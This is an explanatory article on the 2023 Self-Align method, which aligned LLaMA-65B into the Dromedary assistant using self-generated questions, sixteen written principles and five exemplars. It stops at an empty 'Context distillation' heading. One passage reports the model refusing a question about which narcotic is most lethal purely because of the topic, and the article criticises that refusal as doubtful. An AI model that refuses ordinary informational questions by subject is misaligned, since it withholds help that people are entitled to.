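# Self-Align and Dromedary: aligning LLaMA-65B with sixteen written principles

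## What were Self-Align and Dromedary, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Self-Align is a method for turning a raw language model into an AI assistant with very little human-written text. Eight researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed it and first applied it, in the spring of 2023, to LLaMA-65B, a Meta language model with 65 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The resulting assistant is Dromedary. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues describe how the model produces its own training data. It makes up questions, answers them with sixteen written rules and five worked examples in its prompt, and is then trained on the answers with the rules removed.

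At the time, developers usually built assistants by paying people to write or rank tens of thousands of answers, or by training on the answers of an assistant already built that way. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid both methods.

### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and produces, which Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes as "pieces of words". The model generates a passage by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

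A base model continues a prompt with whatever its training text makes likely, so it may not answer a question. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or just as well by nine more questions from the same exam. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

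*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described that further training, which Sun and colleagues still treated as the typical pipeline a year later. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of queries, and the developers train the base model on the pairs. OpenAI used about 13,000 queries for this. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several of the model's responses to the same query, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. OpenAI's data for the reward model covered about 33,000 queries. Finally, the fine-tuned model answers a further 31,000 queries, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring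 answers more likely. This last step uses no new human labels, though the scores derive from the earlier rankings.

OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But OpenAI had to hire 40 contractors to achieve this, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers.

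Sun and colleagues argue that human annotation is expensive and that the annotations may be unreliable, inconsistent, too uniform or biased. The complaint about expense was common, including among Meta's own engineers. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that this stage of training can carry significant computation and annotation costs, and that companies often do it in ways outsiders cannot easily reproduce.

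### What a prompt can do, and what it costs

In-context learning is a cheaper way to steer a base model, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts instructions and a few worked examples before the query, and the model tends to answer the query in the same way as the examples. Ouyang and colleagues found that this closed part of the gap between a base model and a trained one. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with examples 71% of the time.

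OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that this result came from the later training "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The later training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, so it is unlikely to have taught the model much that was new. This explanation is more an interpretation than a finding, but Self-Align relies on a similar idea. If a base model already contains most of what a good answer needs, a careful enough prompt might draw out answers good enough to train on, and people would not need to write them.

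A long prompt, however, takes up space in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both prompt and answer. The first LLaMA had a window of 2,048 tokens, half that of its successor, as IBM's *What is Llama 2?* notes. Self-Align's sixteen rules and five examples take up around 1,800 tokens, which leaves about 250 for the user's question and the reply combined. That is somewhat under 200 words, too few for much of a conversation. This was one reason to move the rules out of the prompt and into the weights. It matters much less now that context windows are longer. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) lists windows of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 2 million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

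### Open models in the spring of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It had trained the largest on 1.4 trillion tokens. The licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta granted access case by case, chiefly to academic researchers and to people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. This gave them a strong model whose weights they could inspect and alter. LLaMA was a base model, however, and Touvron and colleagues later wrote that it and similar public models could match closed base models such as GPT-3 but were not suitable substitutes for ChatGPT.

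Within weeks, other groups began closing that distance by distillation, training LLaMA on the outputs of a system that was already an assistant. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), published on 13 March, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and responses generated by text-davinci-003, a descendant of InstructGPT that OpenAI sold access to. The data cost under $500 and the training under $100. When five student authors compared the two models blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the team, who cautioned that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity.

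LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March, from a team at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and two other universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. Training cost about $300. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

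By April 2023 a university group could build a passable assistant for a few hundred dollars, but Sun and colleagues argue that the saving is partly an illusion. Alpaca needed few human annotators of its own because OpenAI had already employed them to make text-davinci-003, and Vicuna depends on ChatGPT in the same way. These distilled models, they write, "indirectly inherit the dependence" on intensive human supervision. Distillation spreads the benefit of that supervision but doesn't show how to produce an assistant where none exists yet.

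In the Self-Align paper, alignment "from scratch" means starting with a base model that has not been through SFT or RLHF, and training it without answers from an existing assistant. Meta had already pretrained that base model on a vast quantity of text written by people. The researchers also criticise Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of having a model criticise and revise its answers by written principles, for depending heavily on a warm-up with RLHF. They use "alignment" to mean more than obeying simple instructions. The assistant should be helpful, ethical and reliable, and should explain why when it refuses a harmful request.

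A hobbyist who wanted a chatbot in 2023 had little reason to care whether its supervision was distilled from another model. The objection to distillation matters more to a developer who isn't allowed to use the teacher model. OpenAI forbade customers to build competing models with text-davinci-003, and Taori and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for barring commercial use of Alpaca. The objection matters most to developers trying to build an assistant better than any that exists, because they have no teacher to copy. Sun and colleagues refer more generally to situations in which access to existing systems is not feasible or not desired. Dromedary's independence from OpenAI did not free it for commercial use, because LLaMA's licence restricted it anyway.

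### The four stages and the two claims

The recipe runs as follows.

1. In topic-guided self-instruct, the base model writes several hundred thousand questions and tasks, working from a small stock of human-written ones and a list of twenty question types.
2. In principle-driven self-alignment, the base model answers them with the sixteen rules (the principles) and the five example conversations (the exemplars) in its prompt, and before each answer it writes a short passage of "internal thoughts" that names the principles that apply.
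3. In principle engraving, the researchers fine-tune the base model on these questions and answers, but leave out the principles, exemplars and thoughts, so that it comes to answer in the same manner without them.
4. In verbose cloning, they use a further prompt to get longer answers from the engraved model and then fine-tune the base model on those, because the first round of answers had turned out too short and sometimes beside the point.

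Sun and colleagues note that this reverses the usual order. InstructGPT and similar models first learned to follow instructions and had their behavior refined afterwards, whereas Self-Align starts with harmlessness and reliability and ends with helpfulness. Sun and colleagues leave open which order is better.

The Self-Align paper claims that the whole process needed fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, whereas systems such as InstructGPT and Alpaca used at least 50,000 annotations by people or teacher models. It also claims that Dromedary "significantly surpasses" text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on benchmark datasets, although it reports that Dromedary fell short of ChatGPT and Vicuna. Both claims need qualification, because the first depends on what counts as a line and what counts as annotation, and the second depends on the choice of tests and of the judge.

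### Publication and release

The team trained Dromedary in April and May 2023, according to its *Dromedary Model Card*, and posted the preprint on 4 May, less than ten weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. The model is named after a camel, a relative of the llama. Sun and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference, and posted a revised preprint that December.

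The team released the full training pipeline, the prompts with all the human annotations, and the synthetic questions and answers on which it trained the final model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary*, a copy of the code repository's front page. The code's GPL-3.0 licence permits commercial use, but the data's Creative Commons licence does not.

Meta's licence did not let others distribute LLaMA, so the team could not publish Dromedary's full weights. The team had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of additional ones, called the adapter, so it could publish the adapter alone. Anyone who wanted to run Dromedary had to get LLaMA-65B separately and add the adapter to it. The team's description, "open-source", therefore fits the code better than the assistant. The model card lists research on the alignment of language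 models as the primary use.

In July 2023 Meta superseded the base model with Llama 2, which had 40% more training data, twice the context window and a licence for commercial as well as research use. The Dromedary team immediately switched to Llama 2 and built Dromedary-2, dropping the first and last of the four stages. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) then combined written principles with a reward model. By August 2026 Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page no longer listed the first LLaMA.

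As a model, Dromedary is now only of historical interest. The recipe still matters because it is still unclear why it worked. Several things changed together between LLaMA-65B and Dromedary. The model learned the format of a conversation, and it was trained on a quarter of a million or more examples, whose text was generated using a prompt full of principles. A higher score for Dromedary than for LLaMA could be due mostly to the principles, or to the five good examples that followed them in the prompt, with the principles contributing nothing. Sun and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and they put experiments that add or remove single principles first on their list of future work.

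## How did the model write its own training questions?

Sun and colleagues had LLaMA write the training questions because a group that starts with a base model has no users to supply them. OpenAI, by contrast, took some of InstructGPT's questions from people already using its models. About three quarters of LLaMA's questions came from Self-Instruct, a method another group had published a few months earlier, and the rest came from topic-guided self-instruct, Sun and colleagues' extension of that method.

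### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-Instruct* that human-written training tasks are costly to collect and tend to be standard exercises from language-processing research. Their method grows a pool of tasks from 175 that the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote. Each task has an instruction (sort this list in ascending order), an input if the instruction needs one (the list), and an output (the sorted list).

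In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that the model produced earlier. It puts them in a numbered list under a request for a series of tasks and ends the list with a blank ninth entry. A base model naturally continues such a list with more tasks. In the original experiment, GPT-3 kept going until it stopped on its own, reached the length limit or got to number sixteen. The method works on a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant because it requires almost no ability to follow instructions.

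Given some finished tasks as examples, the model then completes each new instruction, usually by writing an input and then the output. This order worked poorly for classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 tended to write sentences that had none. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues had the model name the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each.

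To keep the pool from filling with copies, a filter accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually 2L/(m + n). "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the mountains" have six words each and share five, which gives 10/12, or 0.83, so the filter rejects the newer one. "Which city is the capital of France" and "Name the French capital" share only "the capital", which gives 4/11, or 0.36, so both can stay. Because the filter compares only wording, the pool can still contain a hundred differently phrased questions about the same thing.

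Other rules drop instructions that are too long or too short, or that mention images or graphs, which a text model can't handle. The remaining tasks join the pool and the next round begins. Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and paid OpenAI about $600.

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them and the input suited the instruction in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. Training on this flawed material still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an early version of InstructGPT. These are again ROUGE-L scores, this time measured against reference answers and out of 100.

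Self-Instruct suits Self-Align because GPT-3 had used it to write good questions, even though its answers were poor. Sun and colleagues took only the instructions and their inputs from this process, then had LLaMA write new answers under the sixteen principles. They report no similar check of the quality of LLaMA's questions.

### Alpaca's recipe without Alpaca's teacher

Sun and colleagues followed Alpaca's version of Self-Instruct. According to Stanford's notes on the Alpaca code, that version switched to text-davinci-003 to write the instructions, used a new prompt that spelled out what they should be like, and produced twenty at a time. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. It opens by telling the model to "come up with a set of 20 diverse task instructions".

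Sun and colleagues went back to using a base model, LLaMA, to write the questions, but they reused some of the Alpaca prompt's wording. The wording is a slightly odd fit because it was written for a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With a base model, the examples in the prompt probably influenced the output more than the stated requirements did.

They also sampled loosely, with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.98. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A temperature of 1.0 leaves these probabilities unchanged, whereas a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. A top-p of 0.98 discards only the least likely tokens, which together make up about 2% of the probability. Wang and colleagues had generated instructions with much stricter settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.5. Looser sampling gives more varied questions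 and more strange ones. One sample query in the Self-Align paper's appendix asks the assistant to share a positive thing it has experienced today, followed by the input "Nothing specific."

Sun and colleagues capped each generation at 384 new tokens. To fit within that limit, twenty questions could average at most about 19 tokens, or roughly 14 words, each. Either the questions were short or many of the lists were cut off early.

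### Topics first, then questions

Self-Instruct leaves the choice of subject to the model. Language models do best on what is common in their training text, so Wang and colleagues worried that this method might help mostly with common kinds of task and leave the trained model brittle on unusual ones. They also worried that a model learning from its own output could amplify its social biases.

Topic-guided self-instruct gives people some of that choice back. Sun and colleagues listed twenty types of question that a static model, whose knowledge stops when its training does, "can't answer, or may answer with the wrong facts". The types include questions that require scientific knowledge, knowledge of future events, real-time information or legal expertise. Each type has one human-written seed question.

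The base model then writes the questions in two steps. First, it proposes ten topics for a given question type, and the researchers remove duplicates from the collected topics. Second, it is given twenty hints, each pairing a topic with a question type, and asked to write twenty new instructions that a machine-learning model can't answer or will get wrong. The hints are a sample from the whole collection, so a single batch can cover law, science and future events.

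This example of the real-time type uses an invented topic and question. The researchers supply the type and its seed, and ask the model for ten topics on which people need up-to-the-minute information. If one is air travel, and it isn't removed as a duplicate, it later appears, labelled with its type, as one of the twenty hints in a batch. The model uses that hint to write a question such as "Is this morning's flight from Boston to Chicago delayed?" A model without live data can't answer this, and an assistant that makes up a departure time has failed. The question is stored without an answer.

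Setting a topic before asking for questions makes up for a weakness in the word-matching filter. A model repeatedly asked for questions about current information would probably keep writing about the weather and share prices, in wording different enough to pass the filter. Fixing the topic in advance makes it write about other subjects too, such as airports or hospital queues.

Sun and colleagues say this range of subjects reduces potential biases, but they did not test that. One reason to doubt it is that the topics come from the same base model as the questions. People chose the twenty types, but within each type the model can only suggest topics that its training text makes likely, which is the tendency that worried Wang and colleagues.

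### Was this red-teaming?

The method's full name is Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct. Red-teaming usually means deliberately attacking a system to find out where it misbehaves. Sun and colleagues relate their method to earlier work in which language models wrote test cases to expose harmful behavior in other models, and they call the twenty question types "adversarial".

The term "red-teaming" overstates what this stage did. The generated questions went straight into the training material. There was no assistant to attack yet, and nobody recorded LLaMA's failures or wrote new questions to probe them.

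Few of the seed questions have much to do with harm. One asks for the chemical formula of water, another asks for Lady Gaga's birth name, and most of the rest are also ordinary questions about facts or someone's personal life. Some of the question types do carry risk. For example, a person could be harmed by acting on bad legal advice if the model answers wrongly and with confidence. This risk differs from that of a request for help with a crime, where a correct answer causes the harm.

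"Adversarial" therefore refers mainly to the limits of a static model's knowledge, and some of the seeds don't fit even that meaning well. LLaMA was trained on so much text that it almost certainly learned that water is H₂O. Sun and colleagues don't report testing the base model on the seeds or on the questions it wrote from them.

In the next stage, LLaMA named the principles that applied to each question, which gives a better idea of what the questions were like. The topic-guided questions more often led it to the rules about reciting relevant knowledge, from sources such as Wikipedia, and presenting both sides of a controversy. Ordinary Self-Instruct questions more often led it to the rules for reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creative writing. If the base model's sorting is reliable, the topic-guided method did change the mix of questions. But neither of the two rules that Sun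 and colleagues single out for the topic-guided questions concerns harmful requests or admitting ignorance. Many questions meant to lie beyond the model's knowledge seem to have come out as encyclopedia questions, which it then tried to answer.

The "red-teaming" step in the recipe gave Dromedary far fewer than 100,000 hostile prompts from which to learn to refuse harmful requests. This matters for explaining the model's later behavior.

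### How many questions, and whether they helped

The two methods together produced 366,718 prompts. After LLaMA had answered them, Sun and colleagues discarded the pairs with low-quality responses.

| Method | Human-written seeds | Prompts generated | Pairs kept after answering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 | 267,597 | 191,628 | 72% |
| Topic-guided self-instruct | 20 | 99,121 | 67,250 | 68% |
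| Total | 195 | 366,718 | 258,878 | 71% |

Each seed yielded about 1,900 prompts on average, and Sun and colleagues include all 195 seeds in their total of fewer than 300 lines of annotation. Topic-guided questions were kept almost as often as ordinary ones, but this is weak evidence of how hard they were, because a frank "I don't know" can be a good response to an impossible question.

So many questions were probably unnecessary. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes from their data and rated the models on 252 practical tasks, such as drafting emails and writing code. Performance rose with the number of instructions but had almost levelled off by 16,000. On the more academic test, it levelled off after a few hundred. They then kept the questions and had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers, and the model trained on the new answers did 10% better. For GPT-3, at least,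 once the data contained tens of thousands of questions, improving the answers helped more than adding questions.

LLaMA-65B is a different model, and Self-Align was also meant to teach it when to refuse, admit ignorance or ask for clarification. A model may need to see many kinds of question to learn when each response is appropriate. That would be a fair argument for the topic-guided method, and the researchers could have tested it with an ablation, which means removing one component, training again and comparing the results. They could have trained a second model on the 191,628 Self-Instruct pairs alone, or on the same number of pairs drawn from both sources, and given it the same tests as Dromedary.

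The Self-Align paper reports no such experiment, so it is unclear how much of Dromedary's performance, if any, came from the topic-guided questions. For Dromedary-2, the team replaced the whole stage with existing collections of user prompts, according to Ecosyste.ms.

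## How did sixteen principles and five examples steer the answers?

To answer the 366,718 questions LLaMA had generated, the researchers placed each one at the end of a long, fixed prompt and had LLaMA continue the text. The prompt introduces an assistant codenamed Watson, lists the sixteen principles it must follow, and then gives five example conversations in which Watson applies them. After each new question, LLaMA generated a line or two of "internal thoughts" naming the principles that seemed to apply, followed by the answer.

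Watson was an earlier name for Dromedary. Sun and colleagues kept it for this stage because tokens were limited and "Watson" uses fewer than "Dromedary".

### The sixteen principles

In the prompt, the principles form a single numbered list. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Kind | Principle | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 1 (ethical) | Steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics |
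| | 4 (question assessment) | Check that a question is valid and ethical before trying to answer |
| | 14 (balanced and informative perspectives) | On controversial topics, give the arguments of both sides fairly and at length |
| Honesty about limits | 7 (candor) | Admit not knowing |
| | 9 (static) | The model has no real-time information |
| | 10 (clarification) | Ask for details if a question is ambiguous or incomplete |
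| | 12 (dated knowledge) | The model's knowledge stops in 2021 and may be inaccurate |
| Reasoning | 5 (reasoning) | Reason rigorously and defensibly |
| | 8 (knowledge recitation) | If the subject is in a source such as Wikipedia, recite the relevant paragraphs to ground the answer |
| | 11 (numerical sensitivity) | Read the user's numbers accurately and use them |
| | 13 (step-by-step) | Give the justification in steps before the answer |
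| Style and scope | 2 (informative) | Be accurate, relevant, up to date and engaging |
| | 3 (helpful) | Be positive, interesting and helpful |
| | 6 (multi-aspect) | The model can add detail to cover several sides of a subject |
| | 15 (creative) | The model can write poems, code, essays, translations and so on |
| | 16 (operational) | Attempt tasks that a computer can carry out |

Only twelve of the sixteen principles are instructions. Numbers 6 and 15 describe abilities, and 9 and 12 state facts about the model. The researchers put LLaMA's knowledge cutoff date in the prompt, so the model did not have to infer it.

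Some of the principles conflict. Watson should give up-to-date information (2), yet it has no live data (9) and its knowledge is old (12). It should recite paragraphs from an encyclopedia (8), which can take the place of a direct answer. The researchers let LLaMA resolve such conflicts for each question by choosing which principles to name. They warn that balancing competing principles may lead to unexpected behavior.

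Sun and colleagues write that they brainstormed the sixteen principles, drawing on Constitutional AI, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, and research into prompting. That research had found that models do better on some tasks when they reason in steps or first recite what they remember about the subject. Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, had also led the work on recitation.

The principles borrow more from Bing than "brainstormed" suggests. The technology site BGR and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI systems, both reproduce a list of rules for the Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. Apart from the name, principle 6 is identical to one of Sydney's rules. Principle 5 differs from another mainly in having "logics" for "logic". In principle 3, "helpful" has replaced "entertaining". Principle 15 keeps Sydney's sequence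 of poems, stories, code, essays, songs and celebrity parodies, and adds summaries and translations. So Microsoft wrote most of the wording of four of the sixteen principles, and these four mainly concern tone, thoroughness and scope.

Sun and colleagues call the list exploratory and say that a wider group of stakeholders should redevelop it. They add that people should examine the principles thoroughly because they contain so little information. The list's brevity is an advantage over tens of thousands of human ratings, because anyone can read it all in two minutes. The first principle has a grammatical error in the prompt, which says that Watson "should actively refrain users on" illegal, immoral or harmful topics. The paper's main text has the correct "discourage users from engaging in", but LLaMA received the faulty version. The error may have done no harm, since the rest of the sentence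 makes the meaning clear enough.

### From question to thought to answer

In the first exemplar, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The researchers wrote Watson's internal thoughts in three short sentences: Watson is a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant; the question is about 2025, but Watson's knowledge ends in 2021; and Watson should therefore follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge).

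Watson's answer begins "As an AI language model" and explains that its knowledge stops in September 2021, so it cannot predict who will be president in 2025. Its first numbered point is that Joe Biden was president at the time and that it has no information about later elections. The second advises the user to check a current source. The user replies "Good job! Clear context", and Watson thanks the user in what the prompt labels an automatic reply.

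Every thought in the exemplars opens with the same sentence, identifies the kind of question, and lists principles by number and name. After five such conversations, LLaMA is most likely to follow a new question with a thought of the same form. It then predicts each token of the answer from everything before it, including that thought. If the thought contains the words "dated knowledge", an answer about a 2021 cutoff becomes more likely. The thought repeats a few words from a long list of rules hundreds of tokens back, so those words also appear right before the answer.

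The closing exchange probably marks the end of a conversation so that LLaMA treats the next question as unrelated. The praise may help too, because a transcript in which the user is pleased with every answer ought to continue with another good answer, though this is a guess about how LLaMA processed the transcript.

Sun and colleagues defend the internal thoughts by citing research in which models did better at reasoning, choosing actions and answering knowledge questions when they wrote something down first. But in much of that research, the intermediate text contains part of the solution, such as the first half of a calculation, which leaves the model less to work out. Self-Align's thoughts only classify the question and pick out rules, so the earlier results support the general idea of writing before answering more than this use of it.

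The researchers sampled the answers more strictly than the questions, with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. A token with a probability of 60% is normally twice as likely as one with 30%, but at this temperature it is four times as likely. The answers therefore stayed closer to LLaMA's most probable continuation, and so to the pattern of the exemplars in the prompt.

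The paper's appendix shows how closely LLaMA could follow the exemplars. One generated question asks for the names of the characters in the 2023 season of the television series *Stranger Things*. In its thought, LLaMA classed this as a future event and named principle 12. Its answer then reproduces the president exemplar almost clause by clause, from the September 2021 cutoff to the promise of "the following information" and the two numbered items. The second item again advises checking the latest sources. LLaMA kept the first item even though it had nothing to report there, and used it to state that it has no information about the 2023 season.

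LLaMA also copied grammatical mistakes from the examples. In an example about the weather, Watson says "I can recommend you to", gives one suggestion, and begins the next with "or by watching". Another generated question was about directions from a hotel to a shopping mall. LLaMA wrote that it had no access to live GPS data, continued with "I can recommend you to", suggested a map or a navigation app, and began its second suggestion with "or by asking".

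### What the exemplars demonstrate and what they leave out

One of the five exemplars has a follow-up question, so the prompt contains six thoughts in all.

| The user's question | Principles cited in the thought | Watson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is president of the US in 2025? | 3, 7, 12 | Cannot know; gives the president in 2021 and advises checking |
| Who is Zhiqing Sun? | 2, 3, 7, 10 | Cannot know; asks for more details |
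| Write a program to sort a list of six numbers | 5, 13, 15 | Writes the program |
| What is the output? (follow-up) | 11, 16 | Gives the sorted list |
| What is the weather? | 3, 7, 9 | Cannot know; suggests a forecast or the news |
| Tell me about the alpaca's family | 2, 6, 8 | Gives a short encyclopedia-style passage |

The five examples demonstrate thirteen of the sixteen principles, ten of them only once. Principles 3 (helpful) and 7 (candor) appear three times each, always together and only in answers where Watson cannot give the user what they asked for. Those three answers are also the only ones that begin "As an AI language model".

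LLaMA did not always apply this association. When asked how to explore the beauty of Los Angeles, it cited principles 3 and 13 and gave a straightforward list of sights. Still, three of the five example conversations in the prompt showed the model declining, and Dromedary later made mistakes on some questions very similar to those in the examples.

None of the thoughts in the exemplars cites principles 1 (ethical), 4 (question assessment) or 14 (balanced perspectives). None of the exemplars contains a harmful request, a controversial topic or a question that Watson ought to reject as invalid, which is surprising in a method meant to put harmlessness first. The exemplars include three admissions of ignorance but no refusals.

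The model's refusals must have come from somewhere else, most likely from several parts of the prompt combined. The wording of principles 1 and 4 implies that some topics are off limits, every thought begins by describing Watson as ethical, and the three answers about ignorance provided wording for refusing a user.

All of these are visible in LLaMA's response to another generated question, about which narcotic is the most lethal. In its thought, LLaMA wrote that the user was asking about narcotics, "which is illegal", and named principle 1. The answer begins "As an AI language model, I am unable to provide" the information, the same wording as the exemplar about Zhiqing Sun. The second sentence is a refusal instead, saying that the model is ethical and won't respond to illegal, immoral or harmful questions.

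Sun and colleagues present this refusal as a successful application of the principle, but that is doubtful. Doctors prescribe narcotics, and a public health page might well list the most dangerous ones. LLaMA seems to have refused because of the subject, not because of anything the user wanted to do. An exemplar could have shown the difference between a question about drugs and a request for help selling them. The principle mentions only "topics", which if anything encourages LLaMA to refuse by subject.

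Principle 14 is a more favorable example of what a principle can do without a demonstration. One generated question asks for the assistant's opinion of higher education and whether universities should allow specialized training. LLaMA's output described the topic as controversial, cited principle 14, and gave one argument labelled "Pro" and one labelled "Con". None of the exemplars contains anything similar. LLaMA's output also cited principle 14 often for the topic-guided questions.

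The frequent use of principle 14 is the best evidence in the paper that LLaMA used the list of principles as well as imitating the exemplars, because that number and name appear nowhere else in the prompt. But this is better evidence about the thoughts than about the answers. Plenty of text on the web sets out the pros and cons of disputed questions, so LLaMA might have answered the same way without principle 14.

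### How little room was left

The principles and exemplars took up about 1,800 tokens of LLaMA's 2,048-token window, leaving about 248 for the new question, the internal thoughts and the answer. The researchers capped LLaMA's output at 256 tokens, slightly more than the space left even before counting the question. The 1,800 figure is approximate (elsewhere the paper gives "more than 1.7k"), so a short question and a full-length output may just have fitted. In practice, the window limited the output about as tightly as the cap did.

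The thought used up part of this space. The one about the president has 33 words, probably 50 tokens or more with its numbers and brackets. If the question takes another 15 or so, roughly 180 tokens remain for the answer, or about 135 words. A task that came with its own text could be impossible. For example, a 150-word passage to summarize would take about 200 tokens, and LLaMA would run out of space around the end of its thought.

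This explains why the researchers chose the name so carefully. "Watson" occurs about forty times in the prompt, so a name one token longer would have used up about 40 of the 248 tokens.

The lack of space probably contributed to the short answers, which Sun and colleagues later had to correct with another stage of training. They don't attribute the shortness to the context window, and the examples are another possible explanation. Watson's prose answers in the examples run from about 45 to 65 words, half or less of what would fit. LLaMA copied the phrasing and layout of these answers, so it probably copied their length too.

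Dromedary-2 changed both the context window and the exemplars, so its results don't show which explanation matters more. Its base model, Llama 2, had a window twice as long, which left room for longer exemplars. The team also rewrote the exemplars so that answers more often began with a general statement, went into specifics and ended with another general statement. According to Ecosyste.ms, they took a further exemplar from FastChat, the Vicuna project's code repository. The new model did better even without the stage that had lengthened the answers, but either change could be the reason.

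The window also limited the prompt itself. Another exemplar the size of the one about the president would have taken around 200 tokens, nearly all the remaining space. To demonstrate a refusal, the researchers would have had to shorten or remove something, most obviously one of the three conversations about ignorance. They say that having to fit all the rules into the context is a limitation of Self-Align compared with Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises an answer after writing it and needs only one rule at a time. They note that Anthropic's assistant Claude had at least 58 rules by then. At the average length of Self-Align's principles, 58 rules would come to over 1,000 words and fill well over half of LLaMA's window before any exemplars were added.

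### Which answers survived, and which principles LLaMA named

The researchers discarded the low-quality responses and kept 258,878 question-and-answer pairs, or about 71%. Nobody checked whether the thoughts were true or whether each answer followed its thought.

Mistakes of both kinds appear even among the sixteen examples in the appendix, which Sun and colleagues labelled as cherry-picked. For a question about packing for a tropical holiday, LLaMA wrote in its thought that packing is "a task that is operational for a computer". For a question about the assistant's family, it named principle 10, under which Watson should ask the user for clarification, but it didn't ask for any. For a question about start-ups founded by former engineers from Google, Amazon and Facebook, it named the recitation principle. Its answer, "according to my knowledge from Wikipedia", included Amazon Web Services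 and A9.com, which Amazon set up itself.

LLaMA was also asked to write a haiku in the pattern of five, seven and five syllables. It cited only principle 15 (creative), not principle 11 (numerical sensitivity), and its first line, "Rainy days are boring", has six syllables instead of five. When asked to share something positive that the assistant had experienced that day, LLaMA wrote that it was a static model with no sensors, but then wrote that it had helped many people.

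These errors are mostly harmless, and sixteen examples are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the researchers picked these examples to show the method working, so there are probably many more errors in the other quarter of a million. A thought that names a principle is a reason to expect a certain kind of answer, but it doesn't guarantee one.

The same caution applies to the researchers' statistics on how often LLaMA named each principle. Principles 5, 13 and 15 were common for the ordinary Self-Instruct questions, while 8 and 14 were more prominent for the topic-guided ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two sets of questions seem to evoke different principles. That limited conclusion is reasonable, because the prompt was the same for both sets and only the questions differed.

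Counting the principles named in the thoughts doesn't show whether LLaMA chose them well. Principles 5, 13 and 15 are the three that the researchers cited together in the exemplar that begins "Write a program". Self-Instruct produces many tasks that begin with a verb such as "write" or "create", so LLaMA may have repeated the list from the most similar exemplar. The tasks may also have really called for reasoning, steps and invention, and both explanations could be true.

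Removing principles could have helped show how they steered the answers, but Sun and colleagues did not test the effect of removing any of the sixteen. They could have run a first version of this test without training a model, because the principles were only text in a prompt at this stage. For example, they could have deleted principle 1, had LLaMA answer a few thousand of the same questions, and counted how many refusals disappeared.

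## How were the principles trained into the weights, and why was a second round needed?

In principle engraving, Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA on the answers it had written under the long prompt. In verbose cloning, they trained it again on longer answers from the engraved model. Both rounds use context distillation, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2021.

### Context distillation

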